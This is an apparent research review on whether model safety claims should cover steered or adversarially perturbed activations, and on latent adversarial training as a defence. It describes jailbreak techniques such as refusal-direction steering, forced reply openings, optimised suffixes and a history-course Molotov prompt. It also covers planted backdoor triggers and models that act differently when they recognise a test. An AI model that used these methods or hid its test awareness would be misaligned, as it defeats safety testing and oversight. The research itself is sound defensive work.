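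If a released product includes a steering vector, a guarantee limited to ordinary use has to cover the steered states, and tests of the unsteered model don't cover them. According to the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that in a narrow set of cases it would modify queries and steer the model, without telling the user, to avoid helping with the development of frontier models. After strong objections, it changed course within 48 hours and now visibly sends such requests to a weaker model. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models confirms that an earlier version described the initial form of these safeguards. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their safety tests with the steering switched on, and again whenever they change the vector, its strength or the layers.

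### Tampering with 65 models

None of these experiments compares enough models to show whether those that resist tampering also resist prompts. Che and colleagues made that comparison, mainly for unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, and saved eight versions from each training run. They also included a publicly released model, for a total of 65. They tested what each model still knew with multiple-choice questions, attacked it in 11 ways, and measured how much its score recovered.

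Five of the attacks worked through the input. Two used gradients to search for effective tokens, one searched for fluent-looking additions, one had another language model write and revise the attack, and the last was a prompt written by hand. The six tampering attacks were

- a perturbation of the token embeddings;
- a perturbation of the activations at an early layer;
- pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero;
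- fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text;
- fine-tuning on biology papers by training small added matrices;
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers.

The result is a table with 65 rows, one for each model, and 11 columns, one for each attack. Che and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying quantities that can approximately reproduce the table. Three of these quantities account for 89% of the variation, so you can use a model's three values to estimate fairly well how it will fare under all 11 attacks.

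The 89% is weak evidence that prompt and tampering failures are linked, because the figure could still be high if one of the three components covered prompts and another covered tampering. The first component mainly separates the two attacks that fine-tune on biology from all the others. The correlations between individual attacks are more informative. Input attacks correlate strongly with one another, between 0.78 and 0.97. Tampering attacks have weaker and more varied correlations, both with one another and with input attacks. Still, perturbing embeddings, perturbing activations, pruning and harmless fine-tuning all tended to work better on models that were more vulnerable to prompts.

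The better of the two attacks that fine-tuned models on biology recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts can recover, since prompts will probably recover little if fine-tuning does. They then tried an unpublished input attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Only the institute's staff on the project knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Correlations with the new attack were weaker, and were clear only for pruning and harmless fine-tuning, not for perturbing activations, which is the closest of the six to steering.

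A cautious estimate can also be too high to be useful. The best versions of two methods, RMU and representation rerouting, each left the model with a score of 26% before any attack, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The best input attack raised the score to 34% against RMU and 28% against representation rerouting, while the best tampering attack raised it to 57% and 66%. Tampering raised the score more than input attacks in both cases, as expected, but it ranked the methods in the wrong order, since RMU was more resistant to tampering than representation rerouting but less resistant to input attacks.

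### What the correlations are worth

Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering results help predict how well the most effective input attack will work. They fitted a linear formula that makes this prediction from the success rates of a few attacks, then tested it on models trained with a method left out of the fitting. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when they used only input attacks and 0.83 when they also allowed tampering attacks.

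If the worst result varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, a prediction with a correlation of 0.77 typically misses by about 6.4 points, and one with 0.83 by about 5.6. That's a small gain, and some of it may be luck. Both correlations are for the best set of four attacks. With one input attack held out, there are only five ways to choose four from the remaining input attacks, but 330 ways to choose four from the full list. Those 330 sets include the original five, so the best of them can't do worse, even if the tampering attacks add no predictive information.

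Che and colleagues argue that their test understates the value of tampering. The two strongest input attacks had a correlation of 0.88, so holding out one left a near-duplicate among the predictors. A new jailbreak might resemble none of the known prompts, and tampering tests would then help more. This argument is reasonable, but the weaker correlations with the Institute's attack don't really support it. Tampering results also didn't consistently improve predictions of the average performance of input attacks, as opposed to their worst-case performance. And success in recovering answers to one set of biology questions was a poor predictor of performance on a different biology test from the Institute. So the evidence that tampering predicts input attacks is limited to new attacks on the same task.

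All but one of the 65 models came from eight training runs, at eight points in each. A version from early in a run has unlearned little, so no attack can recover much, while later versions have more for any attack to recover. Part of the correlation could therefore come from how far training had gone, although Che and colleagues gave less weight to the models with poor unlearning. They also warn that the data points are not independent and decline to use the p-values as formal tests.

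What the attacks were recovering also matters. If knowledge of biology remains in the weights, it isn't surprising that several methods can recover it, and that they recover more from models that retain more. Refusal is different, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still have all the relevant knowledge. Most of the disagreement about steering concerns refusals, so the experiment that tests them directly deserves more attention than its size suggests.

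The experiment covered nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning again did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on all but the compliant model. But Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the results of tampering and those of input attacks, which they attributed to the small number of models. They may be right, because with nine models a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment would probably have missed a moderate one. Tampering results did correlate with those of Cascade, a commercial attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. So for refusals, the experiment doesn't settle whether tampering and input-attack results are linked in general.

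### A defence that stopped a prompt but not steering

Mishra and colleagues report a case in which the two kinds of test give almost completely different results. They gave seven models 572 harmful requests in three conditions: with no attack, with the reply forced to begin with the word "Here", and with the refusal direction subtracted. The forced word is an ordinary token, so the resulting state is text-reachable, although not every chat service lets users write the start of the reply. The table shows how often each model failed to refuse.

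| Model | No attack | Reply begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

Steering results roughly predicted the forced-opening results for the first six models, but they would have been badly misleading for the last. Latent adversarial training stopped the forced opening entirely in that model and left steering nearly as effective as before, though one might have expected it to help most against steering.

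The figures for steering probably overstate the harm, because Mishra and colleagues again checked only for stock refusal phrases, so a steered model that rambles would count as a successful attack. Differences in method also make rates from separate studies hard to compare. With no attack, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 39.7% of the requests in this study, 18% in the experiment by Gu and colleagues and none in the one by Korznikov and colleagues. Still, the difference between 0% and 91% is too large for the counting method to explain, since the same rule applied to both.

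The 0% failure rate is impressive, but it covers only one attack and doesn't show that the model would resist other prompts. No failures in 572 requests would put the true rate for that attack on similar requests below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. Che and colleagues attacked nine refusal models, including a version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, and report that all the safety-trained models could be jailbroken, particularly by fine-tuning and Cascade.

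This exception doesn't contradict the correlation that Che and colleagues found, even if we ignore that they measured it for unlearning. A correlation describes a group of models, and a value of 0.83 leaves nearly a third of the variation unexplained. It also depends on how developers trained the models. Suppose that ten models differ only in how much refusal training they received. More training will make a model better at resisting both prompts and steering, so the two measures will be correlated. If someone then trains an eleventh model in a way that blocks prompts but does nothing about the refusal direction, its steering result will do little to predict its prompt result, because the amount of refusal training no longer explains how it differs from the others.

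Developers are always looking for defences like that, so the old correlations may fail for a new model. Testers have particular reason to be wary when the defence is new, or when developers chose it because it did well on one of the two tests.

If steering breaks a model that prompts can't, a developer who treats steering as a cautious estimate may delay a release or make an unnecessary repair. A model that resists steering but fails under a prompt would be much worse, because the steering result would wrongly reassure the developer. Mishra and colleagues' table has no clear example of this. Che and colleagues found one case among 65 with the published input attacks and five with the Institute's attack, but those figures are for fine-tuning, not steering. Nobody has shown that steering alone gives as dependable an upper limit as fine-tuning does. Many-shot jailbreaking is one reason to doubt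 that it does, because it seemed to get past refusal by a different internal route.

Another drawback of testing with full-strength steering is that nearly every model fails. With failure rates between 91% and 100%, the test barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Measuring the minimum steering strength that breaks each model's refusals would be more informative, because testers could then check whether models that require stronger steering also resist prompts better. They would have to try several strengths, since a single result doesn't show how much weaker steering would affect the model. The LessWrong post *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* describes tests on eight small models in which the effect of steering was roughly proportional to its strength only when the steering was weak. At the customary strength, in the median case, the effect was no longer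 proportional on 92% of inputs. So a model that fails at full strength may show half the effect at half strength, or none, and the effect of a prompt that moves it only part of the way is just as hard to predict.

Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting vulnerability to prompts and vulnerability to steering as separate numbers. This seems right for public claims about refusals, but a developer could still use the steering number internally to decide where to look for prompts that cause failures.

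### Steering away the awareness of being tested

Developers also steer models before release to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. They weaken the internal signs of that recognition and run the test again.

Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview has one section on measuring the model's unspoken awareness of evaluation and another on inhibiting its internal representations of being evaluated. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looks in the activations for signs that the model has noticed a test, even if it never mentions one, and then studies what happens when an outside intervention suppresses those signs.

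This concern is plausible. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier ones, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on behaviour. More worryingly, Mishra and colleagues report that a Claude 4.5 model produced almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but that 8% of its behaviour was misaligned in one trial with a vector that suppressed test awareness. However, they cite the card for the earlier Claude 4 models, so the figure needs confirming.

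A failure after subtracting test awareness is better evidence about ordinary use than a failure after subtracting the refusal direction. Subtracting test awareness is meant to remove something that is absent in real use anyway, while subtracting the refusal direction removes something that is present when a real user asks for a weapon. Almost surely no prompt produces the steered activation in either case, but the one without test awareness may be closer to real use in the one respect that matters, which is how the model represents its situation.

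Whether it is closer depends on the vector. Random vectors and vectors for harmless traits can also break refusals, so some of the failures may come from the steering itself. A developer can estimate how many by repeating the test with random vectors of the same length. If the failure rate was 8% with the original vector and 5% with random ones, for example, the loss of test awareness could explain only the remaining 3 percentage points. A stricter check, adapted from Li and Kasneci's method, is to remove the part of the vector that weakens refusals and see whether the failures remain. However, this could remove too much if the model refuses partly because it suspects a test.

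The strength of the push also matters. A developer could record activations from real conversations, find their average position along the test-awareness direction, and move the test states to that position, the way Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector does. If real use averages 2 and a test puts the model at 7, the right push is −5. A push of −20 would produce a state unlike either, and a failure there would be much harder to interpret.

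Even a well-controlled 8% would be an estimate of the failure rate only in real situations that resemble the test scenarios. It wouldn't mean that 8% of real conversations go wrong, because testers write scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, while most users want help with an email or a piece of code. Good behaviour under suppression is reassuring only to the extent that the suppression worked, because the model may still have recognised the test by some other sign.

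Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions wrongly described its environment as a simulation. If Claude had doubted them, it might have been more careful, so suppressing its test awareness could have made it look safer than it was. These failures appeared without steering, and they influenced Anthropic's published assessment more than any steered result did. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

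## Does training against perturbed internal states protect against prompts?

Developers can use perturbed states for training as well as testing. In latent adversarial training (LAT), a program searches for changes to the activations that would make a model comply with a harmful request, and the developer trains the model to refuse while those changes are in place. Almost none of the resulting states could be produced by a prompt. If the training still makes the model harder to jailbreak, then training on unreachable states is useful whether or not a guarantee covers them.

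In the example with one number, suppose the adversary can add or subtract up to 1.0. It can move the ordinary prompt at 1.4 into the unsafe range between 2.0 and 2.6, and training will then make the states the adversary finds there safe. It can't reach the rare prompt at 3.1, so training never deals with that prompt directly. But a real network uses the same weights in every state, so a change that repairs one failure may repair others. Any protection LAT gives outside the adversary's reach depends on this side effect.

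### The training loop

Casper and colleagues divide the model into lower layers f, which turn an input x into activations, and upper layers g, which turn the activations into a reply. If y is the right reply, the objective is

> minimise over the weights: the sum over examples of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, ε is the perturbation budget, and L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the right reply a low probability. The adversary chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the developer adjusts the weights to reduce it.

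This adversary only pushes the model away from the right reply, so the model may just produce gibberish. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary a more specific aim in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Their training data pairs each harmful request with both a refusal and a harmful reply ỹ, and the adversary looks for the δ that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), which makes the harmful reply as likely as possible. Most later work on jailbreaks does the same. One round of this targeted training goes as follows.

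1. Run the model on a harmful request.
2. Calculate which small change to the activations would most increase the probability of the harmful reply, and make that change. Repeat this several times, scaling δ back to length ε whenever it gets longer.
3. With δ in place, update the weights so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely.
4. Run the model on harmless requests, and update the weights to keep its answers useful.

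The next round needs a new search, because the old δ may no longer work on the changed weights.

Step 4 is needed because a model that refuses everything would do perfectly in step 3. Sheshadri and colleagues tried two versions of step 4. The first alternates LAT with ordinary training on harmless conversations. The second adds a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities on those conversations move away from the original model's. The second version generally worked better.

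The adversary can also perturb the token embeddings, before the first layer. The model then still computes the activations in every layer from an input, even though that input isn't made of real tokens. A perturbation at layer 16 of a 32-layer model skips half the computation and can produce activations that no small change to the embeddings would. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that training against perturbations in later layers may do more to remove the mechanisms behind a behaviour, because representations there are more abstract.

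They trained their own jailbreak-resistant models by perturbing both the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate budget for each layer and only at the prompt's token positions. On Llama 2 7B, this combination gave the best average resistance to attacks, but perturbing the embeddings alone had already brought every attack's success rate below 5%, so perturbing the later layers as well could help only a little.

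### The experiments of 2024

Casper and colleagues planted hidden triggers in their models, such as a keyword that makes a Llama 2 model print a nonsense string, and then trained the models further without showing them the trigger. They didn't test jailbreaks. They compared LAT with perturbing the input or the embeddings, and LAT usually gave a better balance between ordinary performance and robustness. On a measure that combines the two, the improvement was 68% greater for an image classifier facing 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack, but only 1.1% greater for a text classifier facing deceptive examples written by people. For the Llama model, LAT was better at removing the triggers with one training dataset and worse with another. In some runs, every kind of perturbation, including random ones, made the trigger harder to remove.

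Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked more directly whether training on vectors protects against text. They perturbed only the embeddings of five small models and then attacked the models with prompts. Three of the attacks were

- an optimised suffix, which is a string of tokens that a program finds with gradients and adds to the end of a request;
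- a jailbreak text that a genetic algorithm evolves;
- rewriting, in which another language model keeps revising the request until it works.

For Mistral 7B, training cut the success rate of the suffix from 87.5% to 17.5% and that of the evolved text from 65% to zero. Rewriting still succeeded 77.5% of the time, down from 90%. For Zephyr 7B, training cut the success rate of rewriting much more, from 87.5% to 10%. Each rate comes from only 40 requests, so a single request changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

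The perturbations seem to have caused the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained two of the models in a similar way without perturbing anything, the suffix attack's success rate changed by at most 2.5 points. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between how well versions of one Gemma model resisted embedding perturbations and how well they resisted suffixes. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four versions, so the correlation is limited evidence.

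The main reason for working with embeddings was to save computation. Finding one perturbation took 20 passes through the network, while an earlier training method that searched for suffixes needed 2,570 passes per suffix. The model produced by that earlier method also refused the request "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb if the user began with "Could you please". It had apparently learned to refuse the blunt phrasing of its training data as well as the content. Embedding training reduced this problem but did not remove it. The Phi-3 model, for example, answered 97.5% of 40 harmless but bluntly phrased requests before the training and 65% afterwards.

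Sheshadri and colleagues then applied targeted LAT to Llama 3 8B and compared it with refusal training without perturbations. Forcing the opening words of the reply succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% after refusal training with perturbations. Optimised suffixes succeeded 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9% of the time. For both attacks, most of the gain came from refusal training itself, unlike in the experiments of Xhonneux and colleagues. Refusal training alone raised the success rate of rewriting from 8.9% to 14.3%, but adding perturbations lowered it to 3.3%. The model trained with perturbations did slightly worse than the original on a general knowledge test (61.3% against 63.8%) and still complied with nearly all ordinary requests.

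However, the model was not hard to break with a plain-language prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues got it to comply by mentioning a school course on 20th-century history, asking about the history of Molotov cocktails, and adding a question about how to make one.

Their most interesting result for the debate about scope comes from five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. They trained these models to prefer harmless answers, with and without LAT, and never showed them the phrase. A separate program scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one phrase, the average score with the phrase in the prompt was −12.9 at the start, −8.7 after ordinary training and 2.7 after LAT. LAT did better than ordinary training for all five phrases. Its weakest result was a score of 0.0 with the phrase and 3.9 without it, so that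 phrase still had some effect.

This is the closest experiment to the RSA-2048 example. The dangerous states were text-reachable, nobody in the training process typed the prompts that reach them, and perturbing other states repaired most of the damage. But the adversary was set up to look for a particular sort of answer. In the experiment by Casper and colleagues, the triggers led to nonsense strings, which the adversary wasn't set up to find, and this may be why LAT removed those triggers less reliably. A model would be harder to repair this way if both its trigger and its bad behaviour were hidden.

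### Starting from better prompts

The perturbations in these experiments all start from plain harmful requests, while a jailbreak may look nothing like one. *MixAT* (2025) introduces a method that first rewrites the request with one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. If R(x) is the set of rewritten versions of request x, the training covers

> { x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

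which is a ball around each rewritten version. Half the training batches use rewritten requests and half use plain ones.

*MixAT* counts a request as broken if any of several attacks succeeds on it. Before the training, Llama 3 8B failed on 90% of 40 requests. Perturbing only plain requests lowered this to 82.5%, and training on rewritten requests without perturbations lowered it to 70%. Alternating between the two methods lowered it to 37.5%, and combining them by perturbing the rewritten requests lowered it to 25%. The two methods repair different failures. Adding some optimised suffixes lowered the rate to 15%, but training took nearly eight times as long.

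Generating new attacks throughout training was also important. When all the attacks came from the original model, the final rate was 52.5% instead of 25%.

The LAT model released by Sheshadri and colleagues scored 40% on the same measure, while a model newly trained with their published code scored 67.5%. Part of the difference may be a trade-off, because the new model also refused fewer harmless requests. The difference still suggests that LAT results depend heavily on settings, as Casper and colleagues found when they tried different layers and budgets.

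### Two sources of error

The clearest account of what LAT leaves out comes from Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They start from two averages of the same quantity:

> true risk = average over the requests people could make of [ the worst loss near that request ]
>
> training risk = average over the requests in the training data of [ the worst loss near that request ]

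A developer wants the true risk to be low but can only work on the training risk. Lowering the training risk can still leave the true risk high for two reasons. The search for a perturbation may miss the worst state near a request, which Hu and colleagues call the optimisation error. The training data may also lack whole regions of natural language, such as requests in the past tense or in a rare language, which is the approximation error. LAT and embedding training focus almost entirely on the optimisation error, using an intensive search for bad states near a small number of prompts.

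To reduce the approximation error, a developer needs many varied prompts that lead to harmful answers. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't easily work out which request would have led to a given answer. A diffusion language model can fill in text on either side of what it already has, so Hu and colleagues gave one the beginning of a harmful answer and had it fill in the request. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in their training data, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that worked best. They then perturbed the embeddings of these prompts in the usual way. They call the whole procedure distributional adversarial training (DAT).

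The tests used several versions of Llama 3 8B and 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark. The table shows the share of behaviours for which each attack succeeded. The scrambling attack makes 1,000 copies of a request with shuffled letters, random capitals and altered characters.

| Training | Optimised suffix | Scrambling | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
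| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts and perturbations (DAT) | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

LAT works well against suffixes and stops scrambling completely, but it does almost nothing against the diffusion prompts. Training on diffusion prompts alone protects against them, but scrambling still succeeds 88% of the time. Only combining LAT with training on diffusion prompts does reasonably well against both diffusion prompts and scrambling.

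The last two rows are the most useful comparison in this literature for the debate about scope. Both use prompts from the same source, and adding perturbations cuts the success rate of scrambling from 88% to zero. The perturbed states almost never match any text, while scrambled requests are text, so training on unreachable states can protect reachable ones. But perturbing embeddings is not enough by itself. DAT also trains on additional prompts, and the row for perturbed embeddings shows that without them, 88% of the behaviours remain open to an attack that anyone could type.

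The success rates for diffusion prompts make the model look easier for a single user to break than it is. The attack draws on 1,024 prompts, and a behaviour counts as broken if any prompt tried on it works. If all 1,024 are tried on each behaviour and succeed independently, a chance of about 0.3% per prompt is enough to break 94% of behaviours, and about 0.04% is enough to break 32%. The number of attempts can't fully explain the success rates, though, because scrambling also gets 1,000 attempts and never worked against LAT.

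A more serious reservation is that Hu and colleagues both trained and tested DAT on diffusion prompts. The test covered different behaviours, but the requests were written in the same way. They motivate the method with past-tense and translated requests, but their main comparison includes neither. The results for MixAT show how much the choice of attacks matters. The version with suffixes failed on 15% of requests in its own paper's test and on 77% in Hu and colleagues' test, which included diffusion prompts, although the two tests also used different requests.

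The effectiveness of the added prompts mattered more than their number. In a separate experiment, training on 16 diffusion prompts per behaviour instead of 1 lowered their success rate on the trained model from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts gave a success rate of 61%, worse than training on a single effective one.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the risk measured on diffusion prompts can be from the true risk:

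> | true risk − risk on diffusion prompts | ≤ 2Mε

M is the largest possible size of the loss. Here ε is the average distance between the prompts that the diffusion model writes for a harmful answer and those that would precede it in natural language. It isn't a perturbation budget. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If ε is 0.1, the two risks could differ by as much as 0.2M. The result explains why a better generator should help, but nobody can measure ε for natural language as a whole. The result also assumes unfiltered prompts, whereas DAT keeps only the most effective ones.

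Even a perfect generator would leave rare triggers uncovered, because the true risk is an average and a prompt that almost never occurs in natural language contributes almost nothing to it. A model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048 could have a true risk very close to zero. DAT therefore brings training closer to the text people are likely to write, which is a small part of all possible text.

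### What the protection costs

Defenders of the narrow scope predicted that training a model to be careful in states it never enters would make it refuse more harmless requests, and Hu and colleagues found that it did. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound alarming, the original Llama 3 8B complied with 66% of requests. This fell to 44% after LAT and to 46% after either embedding training or DAT. Scores on general knowledge and science questions barely changed.

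The perturbations account for only part of this drop. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbations lowered compliance to 54%, and adding perturbations lowered it to 46%. So of the 20 points lost, about 12 came with the additional refusal training and about 7 with the perturbations. This division is rough and based on single models, but it suggests that any training that teaches a model to refuse more kinds of request will cause some of this loss.

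The loss may also be larger than 20 points. *MixAT* reports that compliance with the same requests fell from 98% for the original model to 64% for the released LAT model and 48% after embedding training. The starting figures presumably differ because the two studies ran the test or judged compliance differently.

Developers can choose how much compliance to give up by changing the weight of step 4 of the loop. Hu and colleagues tried a range of weights and found that DAT resisted diffusion prompts better than the other methods at every level of compliance. When they chose a weight that kept the model nearly as compliant as the original, DAT was about as robust as the older methods.

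### Many directions instead of one target

*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of narrowness, in the replies the adversary aims at. In targeted LAT, the target is always a harmful reply written in advance, typically one that complies straight away. Real jailbreaks also get models to answer in character, in code or in another language. DAT varies the prompts, but its adversary still aims at fixed replies.

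Their adversary adds each of 64 vectors separately to the activations at layer 10 and measures the average change in the activations at layer 20 over a batch of harmful requests. It has no target reply and instead adjusts the vectors to maximise the nuclear norm of the 64 average changes, which is large when the changes are big and point in different directions. For example, two changes of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under each of the 64 vectors and to answer harmless ones as it did before.

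This objective has no term for harm, but large changes to how a model processes a harmful request tend to stop it refusing. In one run, 17% of the outputs were harmful with random vectors, and 72% were harmful after two rounds of adjusting the vectors. Different vectors produced different behaviour, including role-play, code and replies in other languages.

Chen and colleagues report the average harmfulness of the replies on a scale from 0 to 100, not the share of successful attacks, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the table. Averaged over seven attacks on Llama 3 8B, the original model scored 15.7, targeted LAT 6.6, DAT 6.3 and the new method 4.2. Nearly three quarters of the new method's improvement over DAT comes from one attack, which hides the request in an encrypted programming task. On that attack the original model scored 22.3, LAT and DAT both about 19, and the new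 method 8.3. The new method did slightly worse than LAT and DAT against prompts that contain a few examples.

The small difference between DAT and LAT here supports the suspicion about how Hu and colleagues tested DAT. DAT loses most of its advantage when the attacks don't include diffusion prompts, at least on an average score. Chen and colleagues didn't test their own method on diffusion prompts, so it may have the same weakness as LAT.

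The new method led to fewer wrongful refusals on Llama than the other training methods. On a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the original model refused 10%, compared with 38% after targeted LAT, 27% after DAT and 20% after the new method. The new method also gave the lowest rate among the trained models on Qwen 2.5 7B, but not on Mistral 7B. Its training data included 1,000 other requests from the same benchmark, which may have helped.

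On the Qwen model, stronger perturbations improved robustness only until the added vectors reached a length of 15. Beyond that, robustness fell slightly, the model refused more harmless requests, and its ordinary answers got worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to pushing the model too far outside its normal range. This somewhat supports the narrow view, because it implies that training on increasingly distant states eventually harms even robustness.

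### The scope that LAT trains on

Of the four candidates for the scope S, LAT comes closest to the balls around the states of known prompts. Its budget keeps the adversary near its starting point, so it doesn't train on all vectors, and it misses most text-reachable states because they are far from any training prompt. MixAT and DAT choose more useful centres for the balls, and Chen and colleagues explore more directions from each centre. They acknowledge that all LAT methods, including theirs, explore only the neighbourhood of existing activations, because they add vectors to them, while real jailbreaks probably lie on a complicated curved surface.

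Even the size of the balls can be hard to state. Hu and colleagues set the radius so high that it had no effect and instead limited the adversary to 20 steps. The training then covers whatever states the adversary can reach in 20 steps. That region depends on the model and the prompt, and nobody could write it down as the S in a safety claim. The training also doesn't show that the model is safe throughout the region, because the adversary tests only the states along its path.

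The attacks that LAT resists best mostly produce states outside the balls. A suffix adds tokens to the request, and each new token has its own activations, but the adversary in LAT can only change activations at existing positions. Xhonneux and colleagues also kept their perturbations of Mistral to 5% of the average length of an embedding, and replacing a token with an unrelated one usually changes the embedding by much more than that. So the containment argument can't explain why the suffix attack's success rate fell from 39% to 9%, because it applies only when S includes the state that the attack produces. The model must have learned something from training inside the balls that also helps it resist attacks outside them.

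*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers the first mathematical explanation of why this happens. Fu and Wang study a simplified transformer that reads pairs of inputs and outputs from a linear formula and predicts the output for a new input. During training, an adversary perturbs the embeddings of the example inputs. Afterwards, an attacker changes some of the inputs themselves. Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the error this attacker can cause, and this limit falls as the perturbation radius used in training grows. The limit also depends on how much the embedding step stretches or shrinks changes to the input. They used this to design a modified form of embedding training, which gave a better balance of robustness and usefulness in tests on six real language models. The proof covers only the simplified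 model, where inputs are continuous and the attacker can change them by small amounts, whereas a person typing a jailbreak replaces whole words.

Several kinds of attack still succeed outside the balls. Diffusion prompts broke 94% of behaviours in the model trained with latent adversarial training (LAT), and steering by Mishra and colleagues broke a Llama model trained with LAT 91% of the time. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on embedding perturbations, they could make every model they had trained start to comply with every harmful request. After LAT, a developer can report success rates for attacks that have been tried, often much lower than before, but cannot truthfully claim that any of these models resists either all text or all vectors.

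## Can a guarantee over all activations be true?

No training method has yet produced a model that withstands every change to its activations, and none can for the standard transformer design. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that, for all values of the weights, a stack of transformer blocks can output any vector if given the right input vectors. So if any final state would lead a model to write something harmful, an attacker who freely controls the activations at any earlier layer can produce that state.

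This is obvious for the last layer. The theorem proves it for middle layers too, where the layers above might have been expected to repair whatever the attacker did.

### Why every final state has an input

A transformer block has two halves, attention and a small neural network, and each half computes

> g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Here x is the running vector and f is the attention step or the small network. LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the numbers in x from each, rescales the result to a fixed length, and applies a learned stretch and shift. A short proof shows that g can output any target y.

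1. Because normalisation fixes the length, LN(x) never gets further than a certain distance from zero, however long x is. A continuous f has limited outputs on a limited region, so f(LN(x)) never gets longer than some number M.
2. We want an x with x + f(LN(x)) = y. Rearranged, this is x = y − f(LN(x)). Call the right-hand side F(x).
3. F(x) is always within M of y, so its length is always less than ‖y‖ + M + 1. F therefore sends the ball of that radius around zero into itself.
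4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function that sends a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. At that point x = F(x), and so g(x) = y.

(Normalisation would divide by zero if all the numbers in x were equal. Real models add a tiny constant to the divisor, which keeps the function continuous.)

In the one-number example, suppose the developer adds a layer to keep the state out of the unsafe range between 2.0 and 2.6. The layer leaves states up to 1 unchanged, subtracts 2 from states above 2, and in between subtracts an amount that rises steadily from 0 to 2. A state of 2.4 now becomes 0.4, which is safe, but a state of 4.4 becomes 2.4. In the notation of the proof, F(x) is 2.4 plus the correction at x, so it always lies between 2.4 and 4.4. F(x) is greater than x at x = 2.4 but not at x = 4.4, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range, in this case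 at 4.4.

A correction that grew without limit would work. For instance, if the layer removed everything above 1, no input would give an output above 1. A normalised block can't do this, because f receives no information about the length of x.

The argument also works when we treat the activations at all positions as one long vector, so it extends from one block to a stack of blocks. For any final state, some input to the last block produces it, some input to the block before produces that input, and so on down to whichever layer the attacker controls. Jiang and Haghtalab note that the proof needs only a continuous normalisation with bounded output, so it also covers RMSNorm, the variant in Llama models.

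### What the theorem doesn't cover

Some components lack this property on their own. For example, if a two-layer network's inner units can't go below zero and all the weights leading to one output number are positive, that number can't fall below a fixed minimum. Attention without normalisation also lacks the property for some weights, because a small output at one position then limits the output at the next. These results offer little reassurance because, as Jiang and Haghtalab point out, a network that can't produce every output may still produce all the harmful ones.

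A more important limit concerns text that the model writes itself. The theorem lets the attacker choose the vector at every position, but in ordinary generation the model's own output determines the next input. Jiang and Haghtalab show that if the output vector goes straight back in, two successive outputs can't be arbitrary. Each block changes the vector at a position by at most a fixed amount, so the second output stays within a fixed distance of the first. (A real model feeds back the embedding of the token it chose, not the output vector, so this result is about a simplified set-up too.)

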